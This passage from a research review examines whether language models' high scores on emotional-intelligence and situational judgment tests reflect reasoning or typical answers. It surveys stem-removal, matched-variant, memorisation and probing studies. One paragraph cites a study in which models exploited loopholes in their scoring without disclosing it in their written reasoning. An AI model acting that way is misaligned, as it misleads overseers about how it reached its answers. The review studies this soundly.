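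This agreement need not come from reasoning, because models also agree on questions that have no single correct answer, as on the creativity tests. *The One-Word Census* (2026) collected answers from more than a hundred models to questions with many equally good answers. When the researchers asked for any word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". When models named a condiment other than ketchup, they chose mustard 91% of the time. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of 20 categories.

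Schlegel and colleagues also found that the models did better on items that people found easier, with a correlation of 0.46. The researchers suggest that people and models may use cues in the text similarly. A test-taker who always picked the most popular answer would show the same tendency, because that answer is correct on items most people get right. So would a careful reasoner, if some stems are clearer than others.

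The modal-answer baseline would be more informative, but the article does not give one. The researchers did post the share of people who got each item right. Wherever that share is above half, the keyed answer must also be the modal answer, so counting those items would give a minimum for the baseline. For a rough comparison, the average applicant on the teamwork test was right on 62% of the decisions and a modal answerer on at least 88%, a lead of at least 26 percentage points. The models lead people by 25 points on these five tests, so typical answers could plausibly produce a lead of this size.

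In the second half of the study, Schlegel and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of the five tests, including the answer keys, and 467 people each took one original test and its new counterpart. People chose the keyed answer 93% of the time on the new STEM items, compared with 69% on the original ones. When ChatGPT-4 wrote the key itself, the action it marked as best was nearly always the one most people would pick.

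People scored 47% on the new GEMOK-Blends, compared with 68% on the original, and on several items only a few of them chose the keyed answer. The researchers suspect that some of the items were too hard or poor, which is more plausible than that ChatGPT-4's keyed answers reflected something in the stories that readers missed.

### Problems with the human comparison

The models outscored people by 30 points on GECo Regulation, one of their largest leads, but this result is the hardest to interpret because people scored close to chance. Test-takers pick two of four thoughts and earn half a point for each of the two adaptive ones, so picking at random would average 50%, and people scored 56%.

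The university students and staff probably know something about which thoughts are helpful, but answered the question as asked. It asks what they *would* think after, say, an unfair remark from the boss, and many people would honestly say that they would brood about it. A chatbot has no such habits to report, so it can choose the thoughts that sound healthiest. To that extent, the gap reflects the difference between how people describe themselves and what a model knows about good advice. GECo Management has a milder version of the same problem, since it asks test takers what they would most likely do.

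The human score on the STEM looks wrong for a different reason. In the original study, 112 Australian undergraduates averaged 52%, but people who took the 18-item short form in a study by Schlegel and colleagues averaged 69%. The old and new human scores differ by at most three points on three of the other tests, and by nine on GECo Management.

The spread of the STEM scores is also oddly small. On a test of 44 items scored right or wrong, luck alone could give a standard deviation of up to 0.075 around an average of 52%. The reported figure is 0.07, which leaves little room for real differences between people. The original study may have given partial credit based on how many experts favoured each option, which would narrow the spread. The 52% would then be on a different scale from the models' 78%, and the effect size of 4.08, the largest in the language-model study, would mean very little.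 The models' lead over the newer 69% average is nine points instead of 26, although the short form may also contain easier items.

The statistical tests treat ten runs of each of six models as if they were 60 people. For the STEM, for example, the degrees of freedom are 170, which is 112 students plus 60 runs minus two. But ten runs of one model are much like one person taking the test ten times, so they add far less information than ten people would. For GEMOK-Blends, counting six models instead of 60 runs lowers the *t* statistic from 7.6 to about 2.4. The effect sizes change less. They are inflated because the runs vary little, which shrinks the pooled standard deviation, and dividing by the standard deviation among people alone lowers each one by about a tenth.

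Schlegel and colleagues calculated the 0.88 and the 0.46 from 105 items, but the full tests have 154. The missing 49 are almost certainly the STEM and STEU items that the short forms leave out, since the five tests have 105 items when the short forms are used (18 + 19 + 20 + 28 + 20). If so, the human scores in the item correlation probably come from the newer participants, who were British and American adults in their thirties on average. The headline human average of 56% comes from other people, most of them students in their early twenties. The newer participants averaged 62% over the five tests, which reduces the models' lead from 25 points to 19.

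The models still lead even without the STEM, whose scoring is puzzling, and GECo Regulation, which has a 50% guessing rate. On the other three tests, they score 22 points above the original human scores and 18 points above the newer ones.

### Results from 2026

The May 2026 study by Lv and colleagues tested nine models from 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, in English and Chinese. The researchers wrote the items with GPT's help, and a panel of psychologists and psychotherapists revised them and decided the answer key. The models' average scores ranged from 40% to 64%. These scores can't be compared directly with those of 2024 models on earlier tests, because this test is much harder to score well on. For three of the five question types, test-takers choose from 62 emotions, and if the key lists two emotions, only that exact pair counts as correct.

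The models did worst on hidden emotions, where none scored above 38% in English. In one item, Mary catches her husband deleting his chats with an ex-girlfriend and asks whether she should leave the two of them alone. The keyed answer is dissatisfaction or anger. In another, a senior employee calls a younger colleague's proposal immature, and the colleague asks, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" The experts chose dissatisfaction or aversion, but most models mistook the colleague's quiet resistance for hurt and answered "grievance".

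Lv and colleagues report no scores for people, so we can't tell whether "grievance" is a common mistake or one peculiar to models. The questions about social judgment have the same problem. In one, you are the best man and saw the groom misbehave at his bachelor party, and the bride asks whether you noticed anything. The keyed answer is to advise her to postpone the wedding if she has serious doubts. Many people would presumably choose another option, telling her to talk to the groom. The models agreed with the key on these questions 57% to 69% of the time in English.

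The test scores did not predict how well models handled conversations. GPT-5 had the second-highest test average in both languages but came last of the nine in Chinese dialogue and eighth in English. Kimi K2 came first in English dialogue with a test average of only 47%. However, the judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models being ranked.

*EuroExec* (2026) gives reason for caution about such judges, concluding that no automatic measure yet matches human graders on tasks of this kind. It tested newer models, including some from mid-2026 such as Anthropic's Fable 5, on 413 business decisions rather than on emotional intelligence. The best of them solved only about half of the problems, while human experts solved over 90%.

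*Granularity paradox*, from March 2026, has data on how typical GPT-5's emotion labels are. Five people labelled emotions using five different sets of categories, and the researchers measured agreement among the annotators with and without GPT-5 as a sixth. An annotator that always chose the most common label would have raised the agreement, because it would match a random person more often than another random person does.

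Adding GPT-5 lowered the agreement for four of the five sets, in most cases only slightly. The largest drop was for GoEmotions, where kappa fell from 0.438 to 0.376 because GPT-5's labels were less typical than an ordinary person's. GPT-5 is in only 5 of the 15 pairs of annotators, so this drop implies an agreement of roughly 0.25 between GPT-5 and a person, compared with 0.44 between two people.

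Two other recent projects use keys that don't depend on popular opinion or a theory. *AttuneBench* (2026) uses a target key. A model reads a real conversation turn by turn and predicts the mood changes the person reported and which of three replies the person preferred. In one mode, the model also receives the person's psychological profile. A model that predicted no better with the profile would probably be giving every person the typical answer.

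*Edustories* (2026) scores answers against what actually happened. Given a teacher's response to a problem in class, the taker predicts whether it worked. Human experts were right 57% to 64% of the time and the models 46% to 58%. The models had particular trouble telling lasting success from short-term success. The best of them was Qwen-3-30B, a fairly small open model, so stronger ones may well do better. Still, the models did not show their usual large lead over people on this test, the only one here scored against real outcomes, though the people who took it were experts.

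### Which patterns fit which account

Both accounts predict high totals, near misses and better scores on the items that people find easy, so the models' departures from the majority are more useful for telling them apart. GPT-4 gave untypical answers in one area of the MSCEIT, the items Claude got right on the teamwork test were unrelated to those the applicants got right, and GPT-5 was an untypical annotator. At least on these tasks, these models do not simply reproduce the most common human answer.

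A looser version of the typical-answer account fits better. Models may give the answer typical of a certain kind of text, such as advice from psychologists, therapists and management consultants. That would explain the high scores on GECo Regulation, where the adaptive strategies are the ones self-help books recommend, and why Claude sided with the consultants against most of the applicants. The reasoning account also predicts both results, provided that the advice is good. It less easily explains mistakes that all the models share, though they may share a flaw in their reasoning. Separating the two explanations would require test items on which the standard advice is wrong for the person described, and none of these studies identified any.

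## Does the answer depend on the situation described?

Someone who knows the standard advice can sometimes pick the right answer without reading the situation. Researchers can measure how often this happens by removing the situation and showing test takers only the answer options.

### Removing the stem

In *How “Situational” Is Judgment in Situational Judgment Tests?*, Krumm, Lievens and colleagues (2015) used a common teamwork test of 35 items, each with four options. About half of their 436 participants took the full test, and the rest saw only the options. Those who read the situations averaged 20.64 correct answers, and those who did not averaged 17.67. Random guessing would give 8.75, so the group that saw only the options had three quarters of the other group's advantage over guessing.

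Removing the stem made no significant difference for 71% of the items under a strict threshold that allows for the large number of comparisons, and for 46% under the ordinary threshold. In a second study, 552 pilots answered ten items each from tests of teamwork, integrity and flying judgment, and the corresponding figures were 63% and 43%. The pilots averaged 19.68 out of 30 with the stems and 16.52 without them, so they also kept about three quarters of their advantage. Some of the items that showed no significant difference may still have become slightly harder. But two of the ten teamwork items were clearly easier without the stem, so reading about the situation must have led some pilots away from the keyed answer.

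To see how people do this, the researchers asked 40 other people to think aloud while answering teamwork items without stems. When they mentioned whether a behaviour is generally good for a team, they were right 63% of the time, compared with 42% when they did not. Comparing the options with one another made no significant difference. Krumm and colleagues conclude that people who do well without the stems rely on general rules about what works.

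Lievens and Motowidlo (2015), in *Situational Judgment Tests*, argue that situational judgment tests mainly measure general knowledge about which traits are effective, such as that agreeable behaviour usually works better than disagreeable behaviour. People learn this from parents and school before they have a job. If that is right, both people and models can do well on these tests by knowing what usually works.

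Critics reply that the options describe the situation too. In one item from the pilots' test, all four options begin with declaring an emergency. Three involve switching off most of the electrical equipment, and they differ in where to land. A pilot who has not read that the alternator failed can still work out much of this from the options. *Is it all in the eye of the beholder?* (Freudenstein, Schäpers and colleagues, 2020) tested this idea in three studies with a total of 1,239 people. How people perceived the situation predicted their answers to most items, even when they had seen only the options. So someone who answers without a stem may still be judging a situation they have inferred from the options.

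The stem also matters more for some items and purposes than for others. In the first study by Krumm and colleagues, the ten items harmed most by removing the stem had options describing specific courses of action, such as how to involve the team when preparing training material in a hurry. In *The role of Situations in Situational Judgment Tests*, Schäpers, Mussel and colleagues (2020) found that tests without stems predicted overall job performance about as well as complete tests, but were worse at predicting narrower outcomes such as interpersonal adaptability, which a counsellor needs when a client reacts unusually.

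Stems made even less difference in *Effects of situation descriptions on the construct-related validity* (Schaepers, Freudenstein and colleagues, 2020). The same 158 people took versions of a personality situational judgment test (SJT) with and without stems. Their scores correlated with their self-rated personality at .45 with the stems and .46 without. But people taking this test choose what they would do, and there are no correct answers. A sociable person can choose the sociable option without knowing the situation.

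Removing the situation descriptions should affect scores very differently across the five tests that Schlegel and colleagues gave to language models. The STEU's options are only emotion words, so scores should fall to about 20%, and a model that stayed well above that would probably have memorised the key. On GECo Regulation, someone who knows which thoughts psychologists consider adaptive should score almost as well without the descriptions. The effect on GECo Management should be somewhere in between, because its options contain details of the story but no single conflict strategy is right more than a fifth of the time. Nobody seems to have published results for language models given only the options on any of the five tests.

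Researchers have run this check on models with other kinds of questions. *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2021) calls the result the answer-only baseline and says it should ideally be close to chance. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) found that all 12 models they tested scored far above chance on science and general-knowledge questions when given only the options. GPT-5 got 56% of grade-school science questions right this way. The models often tried to guess the missing question. On the science questions, their guess matched the real question in 83% of cases when they chose the right answer, compared with 9% when they chose a wrong one. This resembles the pilots' reconstruction of the emergency, so a high score without the question doesn't prove that a test is flawed.

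The closest thing to a social version of this check uses SocialIQA, a set of 38,000 questions about everyday situations, such as why Jordan leaned towards Tracy to tell her a secret. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) flagged 23% of the SocialIQA items they sampled as having a shortcut, meaning that models chose the right answer from the options alone but guessed the question incorrectly.

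The method would flag even more items if a model guessed at random. Each SocialIQA question has three options, so the model would get a third of them right, usually having misidentified the question. When the models saw the full question, they were no more accurate on the flagged items than on the others (80% on both). So there is little sign here that shortcuts raise scores.

The way people wrote the options may explain this. In *SocialIQA*, Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) got wrong options by asking workers for the right answer to a related question, so the wrong options should sound as natural as the right one. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) found no success at answering from the options alone on one set of law exam questions, and also attributes this to how the options are written rather than to the subject.

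### Changing one decisive fact

A model's answer may depend on the stem but not on the fact in it that should decide the answer. Researchers test for this by changing only that fact, so that a different answer becomes correct.

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, did this with a story about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Sam cannot see inside the bag and reads the label, so she should believe that it contains chocolate. GPT-3.5 got this right. Ullman then changed the story to give Sam reasons to know what was really in the bag or to ignore the label.

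| Change to the story | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend she believes has told her it is popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

In another story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark then moves the cat to a box. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that John would think the cat was still in the basket, but it predicted the same about Mark. Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a good average. If a machine answers a hundred small multiplications correctly but fails on 213 × 261, it has probably not learned to multiply.

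These failures do not always show which ability a model lacks, though. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-container story step by step. They found that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. Such a model may be able to reason about beliefs but lack some common sense about what people can see.

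Newer models handle most of these changes. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini on new stories based on Ullman's patterns, since his originals might have been in their training data. The models solved most of the label stories and all of those in which someone tells the absent character about the move. They failed almost completely on the four stories in which the character could see that the object had moved, because the containers were transparent or the object was on top of them. GPT-5 got half marks on two of these stories, and the other models scored zero on all four.

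In one of these stories, Lin moves Adu's flower from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase while Adu is at school. Claude wrote in its reasoning, "This is a classic false belief task", and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suggest that these stories require the reader to picture the scene. But the models did well on the label stories with a transparent container, which also depend on what someone can see. Ullman's version of that story explicitly states that you can see what is inside, which may help the models.

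The flower story may also be a poor item. Claude's summary of it doesn't mention Adu looking around the room. If the story doesn't either, many people might say that Adu would go to the chest first. De Haan and colleagues tested only models, so we don't know how people would answer.

Clearer evidence of stock answers appears in results they reproduce from an earlier study by Kim and colleagues. In some of that study's benchmark stories a character has a false belief, and in others the character's belief is true.

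| Model | Correct on false beliefs | Correct on true beliefs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 36% | 68% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64% |

With more reasoning effort, o3-mini scored nearly perfectly when the character was mistaken but much worse when the character was right, and its average did not change. The model seems to have learned to answer as if characters in this sort of story hold false beliefs. More effort does not always have this effect. It raised o1's score on true beliefs from 37% to 49%. Still, o1-preview would have scored perfectly on a test that included only false beliefs.

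It is therefore better to score matched versions together and give credit only when the model gets both right. If the stories in the table came in matched pairs, o1-preview could have solved at most 36% of the pairs, despite its average of 68%.

A model can also identify the decisive fact and then fail to use it. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) cites results from SimpleToM, a set of two-sentence stories in which a character is unaware of something, such as a hidden defect in a grocery item. Leading models at the time correctly answered over 95% of questions about the character's state of mind, but under 50% of those that involved predicting the character's behaviour and under 25% of those that involved judging it. Each question has two options, so a score below 25% is much worse than guessing and suggests that the models consistently favoured the wrong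 answer. A model might similarly identify that Alfonso is about to lose his job and still answer that he feels relief.

Nobody seems to have published matched versions of STEM or STEU items, but they are easy to write. In the STEM item about Surbhi's unfriendly new workplace, the usual advice would be to make an effort to talk to people, but the options also include concentrating on his work and leaving the job. Here are three possible additions to the stem.

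| Added to the stem | Best answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Make an effort to talk to people |
| The office is on the fourth floor, above a bank. | Make an effort to talk to people |
| The job is two days of marking exams in a room where talking is forbidden. | Concentrate on his work |
| His colleagues are tense because the company has stopped paying wages. | Leave |

A model that gives the usual advice about a new job with unfriendly colleagues will answer two of the four versions correctly, but it gets no credit if the researcher requires all four to be correct. The sentence about the fourth floor tests whether a model changes its answer whenever the stem changes.

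These answers would need checking with people before anyone used them, since Surbhi, for example, might do better to stay until he has found another job. The added facts also stand out in such a short stem, because test authors rarely mention a wage dispute unless it affects the answer. A longer stem with several ordinary details would make the test harder. As with Alfonso, passing would rule out only the stock response to a familiar scene. A model could still pass by giving the typical answer, because most people would presumably change their answers too.

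### Checking for memorised items

A model that has seen an item with its answer may not need to judge the situation. The items of the STEM, STEU and GEMOK-Blends are public, while those of the two GECo tests are protected. In the study by Schlegel and colleagues, the models averaged about 80% on both groups of tests, and their lead over people was larger on the protected tests (30 percentage points, compared with 21 on the public ones). If memorisation explained most of the models' success, we would expect a larger lead on the public tests.

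This is weak evidence, because the two groups contain different tests. The GECo tests may be easier for models, which could hide any benefit from having seen the public items. The low human scores on GECo Regulation are also hard to interpret. Protected items can leak too, and authors often print a few as examples in their articles.

A model that had memorised the published answers to the STEU and STEM should get nearly everything right, but the models missed 22% of the items on each test. They may have memorised some of the answers, but they can't have memorised and used them all.

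Newly written items are a more direct check. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025) used a program to generate stories about who knows what. GPT-4 and DeepSeek R1 scored perfectly on a copy of the best-known false-belief story, in which Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, but did far worse on randomly generated stories of the same length. Twelve students averaged 96% on a set of the generated stories, so people could follow them. Random stories may still be harder than one with a sensible plot, in which case the models' familiarity with the well-known story explains only part of the gap.

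Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues compared the SocialIQA items they could find online with the rest. Models got 100% of the online items right and 80% of the others, though the 100% figure may be based on very few items. Averaged over 12 benchmarks on various subjects, the scores were much closer, at 78% and 76%. Even this small difference need not come from memorisation, because the items people copy onto websites may differ in difficulty from the rest.

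New items can also have shortcuts. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) examined ExploreToM, a benchmark of stories about people moving objects. One rule is to answer questions about rooms by naming the only or most prominent room in the story. Another is to answer most questions about containers by naming the last container mentioned, or the first if the question is about the beginning. A model could get 75% of the answers right by following these two rules, without tracking what any character believes.

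The best design would compare old and new items for both people and models. Suppose people score 5 points lower on the new items and a model scores 15 points lower. The new items are probably somewhat harder, and the model's extra 10-point drop suggests that it benefited from having seen the old ones. Schlegel and colleagues already have the human data, because their participants took both an original test and its ChatGPT-written counterpart. Other models could take the same new tests, although an answer key written by ChatGPT-4 might favour models that resemble it.

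### Comparing answers with and without written reasoning

If a model works out its answers from the situation, it should do better when it can write out intermediate steps, at least on difficult items. De Haan and colleagues tested Claude with and without written reasoning. Its overall score on Happé's Strange Stories, a published test about lies, jokes, sarcasm and the like, was the same either way. On the ten altered stories that did not depend on seeing a moved object, Claude scored 100% with reasoning and 70% without.

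In one of these stories, Jake puts toys in a shoebox and labels it "nike shoes" himself. When Claude answered without written reasoning, it said that Jake would believe the box contained shoes because the label would override his memory. When the researchers asked why, it reconsidered and gave the right answer, and it got half marks.

This pattern makes sense if a stock answer is enough for familiar stories but the answers to altered ones have to be worked out. But it comes from one model and a handful of stories, and reasoning did not help Claude with the four stories about visible objects. De Haan and colleagues think that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, without giving them a new ability.

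The effect of asking for reasoning can also depend on the prompt's exact wording. *An appraisal-based chain-of-emotion architecture for affective language model game agents* compared three ways of giving STEU items to GPT-3.5, one of which asked it to appraise the situation before answering. GPT-3.5's scores varied with the prompt, but this could be due to the appraisal itself or to other differences between the prompts.

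*EmoBench* (2024), a test of emotional intelligence for models, has a direct prompt that asks for the "correct answer" and a step-by-step prompt that asks for the option the model predicts the people in the scenario would choose. These may be different questions, because the option someone is likely to choose isn't always the best one.

A model's written reasoning may leave out what produced its answer. De Haan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, in which models that exploited loopholes in their scoring rarely said so in their written reasoning, at least when they didn't need that reasoning to exploit them. A sensible explanation of Alfonso's relief is therefore weak evidence that the model reasoned its way to the answer. Claude's remark about a "classic false belief task" is more useful, because Claude names a familiar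 pattern and then gives an answer that fits the pattern better than it fits the story.

### Looking for appraisals inside the network

Researchers can also look at the network itself. As a model processes a stem, each layer produces a long list of numbers, *h*. A *probe* is a simple classifier that uses these numbers to predict something, such as whether the event was welcome. In its simplest form, it computes a weighted sum, *w* · *h* + *b*, and the prediction is yes if the result is above zero. Researchers fit the weights *w* and the constant *b* on examples with known answers.

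*Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) used probes to find where information about emotions was strongest in several models. It then looked for the kind of appraisals Roseman's theory describes. The study concludes that the models' representations are psychologically plausible and that models use something like appraisals when they infer an emotion.

A successful probe shows only that the information is there, and the model may not use it. Researchers can test this by changing the numbers to

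*h*′ = *h* + *αw*,

where *α* sets the size and direction of the push, and seeing whether the answer changes. In Alfonso's case, a push towards "he wanted to keep what he lost" should turn relief into sadness. The 2025 study also made changes of this kind, and the emotions in the models' output shifted roughly as appraisal theory predicts.

This is better evidence than a probe alone, but the push may do more than change an appraisal. The direction for "he lost something he wanted" may overlap with the direction for the word "sadness", in which case the researchers would be inserting the answer themselves. As a control, they could ask the model whether Alfonso had wanted his supervisor to stay. The answer should change if the push changed only the appraisal, but not if the push was towards "sadness".

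Even a clear result would fit both accounts of the models' scores. People's answers depend on appraisals such as whether an event was welcome and who caused it, so representing these appraisals would also help a model that merely predicts what most people would say. The result would be more informative for an item on which the appraisals point to one emotion but most people choose another.

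## Items on which the popular answer is wrong

The typical-answer and reasoning accounts differ most clearly on items that most people get wrong, so a few such items distinguish the two accounts better than many ordinary ones. Suppose a test has four of these items. One model works out its answers and has an 80% chance of getting each right, while another gives popular answers and is right by accident 10% of the time. The first model has an 82% chance of getting at least three right, compared with 0.4% for the second.

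To write such an item, a test author needs a reason to say that the majority is wrong. The most direct reason is that the person in the story disagrees with the majority about what he or she felt.

### What the person reported feeling

*GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective* (Tak and Gratch, 2024) used 1,200 short accounts of real events. The people who wrote the accounts had chosen an emotion and rated the event on 21 appraisals, such as how sudden or pleasant it was. Five readers had then judged each account from the text alone, and GPT-4 did the same. The table shows agreement on some of the appraisals, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level.

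| Appraisal | GPT-4 and author | Average reader and author | GPT-4 and average reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Suddenness | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Effort needed | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Predictable consequences | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

GPT-4 agreed more with the average reader than with the author on 20 of the 21 appraisals, and also on the choice of emotion. This gives only limited support to the typical-answer account, because an average of five ratings is steadier than one person's rating, and any sensible judge would tend to agree with it more. A better test is how well GPT-4 and the average reader predicted the author's ratings. GPT-4 did slightly worse on 15 appraisals and slightly better on six. It therefore predicted the author about as well as the five readers' average did, as one would expect from a model that gives typical answers. However, a careful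 reasoner would have done better only if the accounts contained clues that the readers had missed.

Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent but Unfeeling*, collected about 33,700 Reddit posts in which people named their own feelings, with phrases like "I feel" or "I am" followed by an emotion word. They hid the word and asked 14 models to supply it. In one post, where the hidden word was "afraid", someone has just got a film role and is scared that the director will find out they lack acting experience. The posts average 259 words. Together they contain 251 different emotion words, so guessing at random would almost never work.

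Requiring exact matches is harsh, because "angry" and "furious" are nearly the same answer. Shu and colleagues therefore also gave each word a profile recording whether people associate it with each of eight basic emotions and with positive or negative feeling. "Angry" and "furious" have the same profile, so either would count as a match for the other.

| Model | Exact word | Same profile |
|---|---|---|
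| GPT-4o, shown four similar posts with answers | 36% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 39% |
| RoBERTa | 32% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 26% | 34% |
| Flan-T5 large | 5% | 10% |

RoBERTa's result is the most surprising. This small 2019 model, trained only to fill in missing words, did about as well as the far larger GPT-4o. Predicting which word usually fits a passage seems to be enough for a score of this size.

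Asking the models to think step by step made most of them worse. Gemma 2 (27B) fell from 27% to 15% on exact words, while GPT-4o hardly changed. The Gemma models also began to give answers in the wrong format, so these results don't clearly show that reasoning fails to help.

The best models overused a small set of words, including "anxious", "overwhelmed", "frustrated" and "grateful". They wrote "frustrated" or "anxious" where people had written "disheartened", "irritated" or "restless", and they often chose milder words, such as "angry" for "furious" and "afraid" for "terrified". These stock answers differed from the words the writers themselves used most, such as "happy", "scared", "sad" and "tired".

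Shu and colleagues then took 213 posts for which GPT-4o's word and the writer's word had different profiles. They showed both words to three emotion experts without saying which was which, and counted the majority's choice.

| Experts' majority choice | Posts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o's word | 97 |
| The writer's word | 89 |
| Both fit equally well | 5 |
| No majority | 22 |

The difference between 97 and 89 could easily be due to chance. If the experts' choices were the answer key, the writers would have been wrong about their own feelings on roughly half of these posts. All three experts made the same choice on only 36% of the posts.

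When they preferred the writer's word, their most common reason was that it fitted other details in the post. When they preferred GPT-4o's, they more often said it was more specific or closer to how theories define the emotion. This is consistent with the looser version of the typical-answer account, in which a model gives the answer a psychology text would give.

### Mistaken and idiosyncratic self-reports

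These writers may be a poor standard, because some choose words carelessly and some have feelings that nobody could infer from what they wrote. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 people to label the emotions in 729 of their own social media posts. One person had used a smiley in a post introducing a pet dove, and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism. A stranger might guess love, but little in the post suggests optimism. Others marked plainly emotional posts as neutral. Li and colleagues suspected that some labels were spurious but kept them, because nobody can check another person's feelings from outside.

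Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still matched the writers' labels better than human readers did. The models' average F1 score, which rises as a reader finds more of the writer's labels and falls as the reader adds wrong ones, was 0.40. Human readers of the same age group, gender and race as the writer scored 0.32, and other human readers scored 0.28. All of these scores are low, partly for the reason given in the objection.

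Noise in self-reports doesn't explain everything, because some self-reports are quite predictable. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) used recordings of people who talked for about two minutes and then rated how positive they felt. A small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20B, predicted these ratings from the transcripts with an agreement of 0.34, where 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.8 on the monologues that the same model had judged most personally significant to the speaker, and was near zero on the least significant ones. If self-reports were mostly noise, no subset should be this predictable. However, agreement also rises when the feelings in a group vary more, and the most significant group may be small.

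Models trained on observers' judgments could predict from the audio how calm or excited other observers would rate the speakers, with an agreement of 0.48, but their agreement with the speakers' own ratings was only 0.03. These models would therefore score very differently under a key based on observers' ratings and one based on the speakers' own.

Using experts' judgments in place of the person's own doesn't solve the problem either. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared crowdworkers' and trained experts' ratings of supportive conversations with the support seekers' own ratings, such as whether they had felt understood. The crowdworkers agreed with the support seekers more than the experts did (a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11). The support seekers mostly gave high ratings, so they may have been generous. Even so, the experts were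 evidently judging something other than how the conversations had felt to the support seekers.

Some posts in these datasets contain a clue to an unusual feeling and others don't, so a low score can't show that a model ignored the facts.

### Items that most people miss

Answer keys based on theory or expert panels can also contradict the majority. The best published candidate for a test where this happens is GECo Management, which covers how to handle a colleague's or client's emotions. Schlegel and colleagues report that people averaged 45% on it and models 75%. The low human average does not establish that the majority was usually wrong, or that the models chose different answers from the majority.

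As with the other tests, an average can't show whether the most popular answer to an item is wrong. If 45% of people choose the keyed answer on an item with five options, it may be the most popular answer, or 50% may choose one of the wrong options.

Popular answers alone could produce the models' 75% only if the keyed answer is the most popular one on at least 15 of the 20 items. DeepSeek V3's score of 85% would require 17. If the keyed and most popular answers coincide on only ten items, DeepSeek must have answered at least seven correctly against the popular choice, so typicality alone could not explain its score. But the published averages are compatible with 17 matches. The newer participants in the same study averaged 54%, so it isn't clear that people score below half on this test.

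The six models' scores ranged from 67% to 85%, which is weak evidence against the idea that they only give typical answers. If they had all given the same population's most popular answer to every item, their scores would be identical, so at least some models must have chosen other answers on some items. But they may have misjudged which answers were popular, so the spread is little evidence that they reasoned their way to an answer.

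Item scores would sometimes show whether the keyed answer is the most popular. An answer chosen by more than half of people must be the most popular. On an item with five options, if fewer than 20% chose the keyed answer, some other option is more popular, because the other four share more than 80% of the answers. Between these limits, one needs to know how many people chose each option.

The most promising result comes from the German teamwork test that Mittelstädt and colleagues gave to chatbots. Claude chose the keyed best option for Situation 2 in every run, while only 26% of the applicants did. Another option was probably more popular among the applicants, but the published figure doesn't prove it. With four options, 26% could still be the largest share if the other applicants split almost evenly.

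Even a model proven to choose the correct answer over the popular one may not have reached it by reasoning. It may have read the theory behind the answer key and recognised the recommended strategy. Matched versions of the item would help test this, since a model relying on memory should keep choosing that strategy after a change in the story has made it wrong.

### Groups that differ from the majority

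An answer that is right for most people can be wrong for a particular group, so a model's typical answers must be typical of some group. Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, tried to find out which group. They asked 11 models to estimate, on a five-step scale, what share of people would agree with each of 400 rules of thumb about everyday behaviour. They compared the models' answers with the most common answers in different groups of American annotators.

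Nine of the 11 models were closest to people aged 18 to 29, and the other two to people in their thirties. All were closest to people who had never married and had no children. Eight were closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000, which led the researchers to conclude that models reflect younger and wealthier adults. But the other three, including GPT-4o, were closest to people earning under $30,000, so the finding about age is more convincing than the one about income.

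Even the finding about age is uncertain. The 100 annotators agreed with one another no more than chance would predict, so a group's most common answer may have been only slightly more common than the next. The format of the question also had a large effect. For rules drawn from online confessions, Llama 3.1 (8B)'s answers were on average 0.77 steps from the annotators' most common answers with one prompt and 2.56 steps with another.

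Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, found a case in which newer models miss the typical answer altogether. They asked 871 American raters how people close to the offender, acquaintances and strangers would and should react to 450 minor and more serious offences taken from Reddit, such as a man wearing his friend's and brother's underwear. The expected reaction depended heavily on the relationship.

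| Observer | Would do nothing | Would confront the person, verbally or physically |
|---|---|---|
| Family or close friend | 22% | 35% |
| Coworker or acquaintance | 38% | 12.5% |
| Stranger | 60% | 8% |

Six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, predicted more punishment than the human raters did, especially gossip and verbal confrontation. When asked what observers *should* do, the models favoured gossip less and confrontation more, while people still preferred restraint. The larger commercial models leaned towards doing nothing when the observer was a stranger, but the models' average F1 score for predicting whether an observer would punish the offender still fell from about 0.8 for close relationships to 0.48 for strangers. Part of this fall may be because strangers punish less often, which makes their punishment harder to predict.

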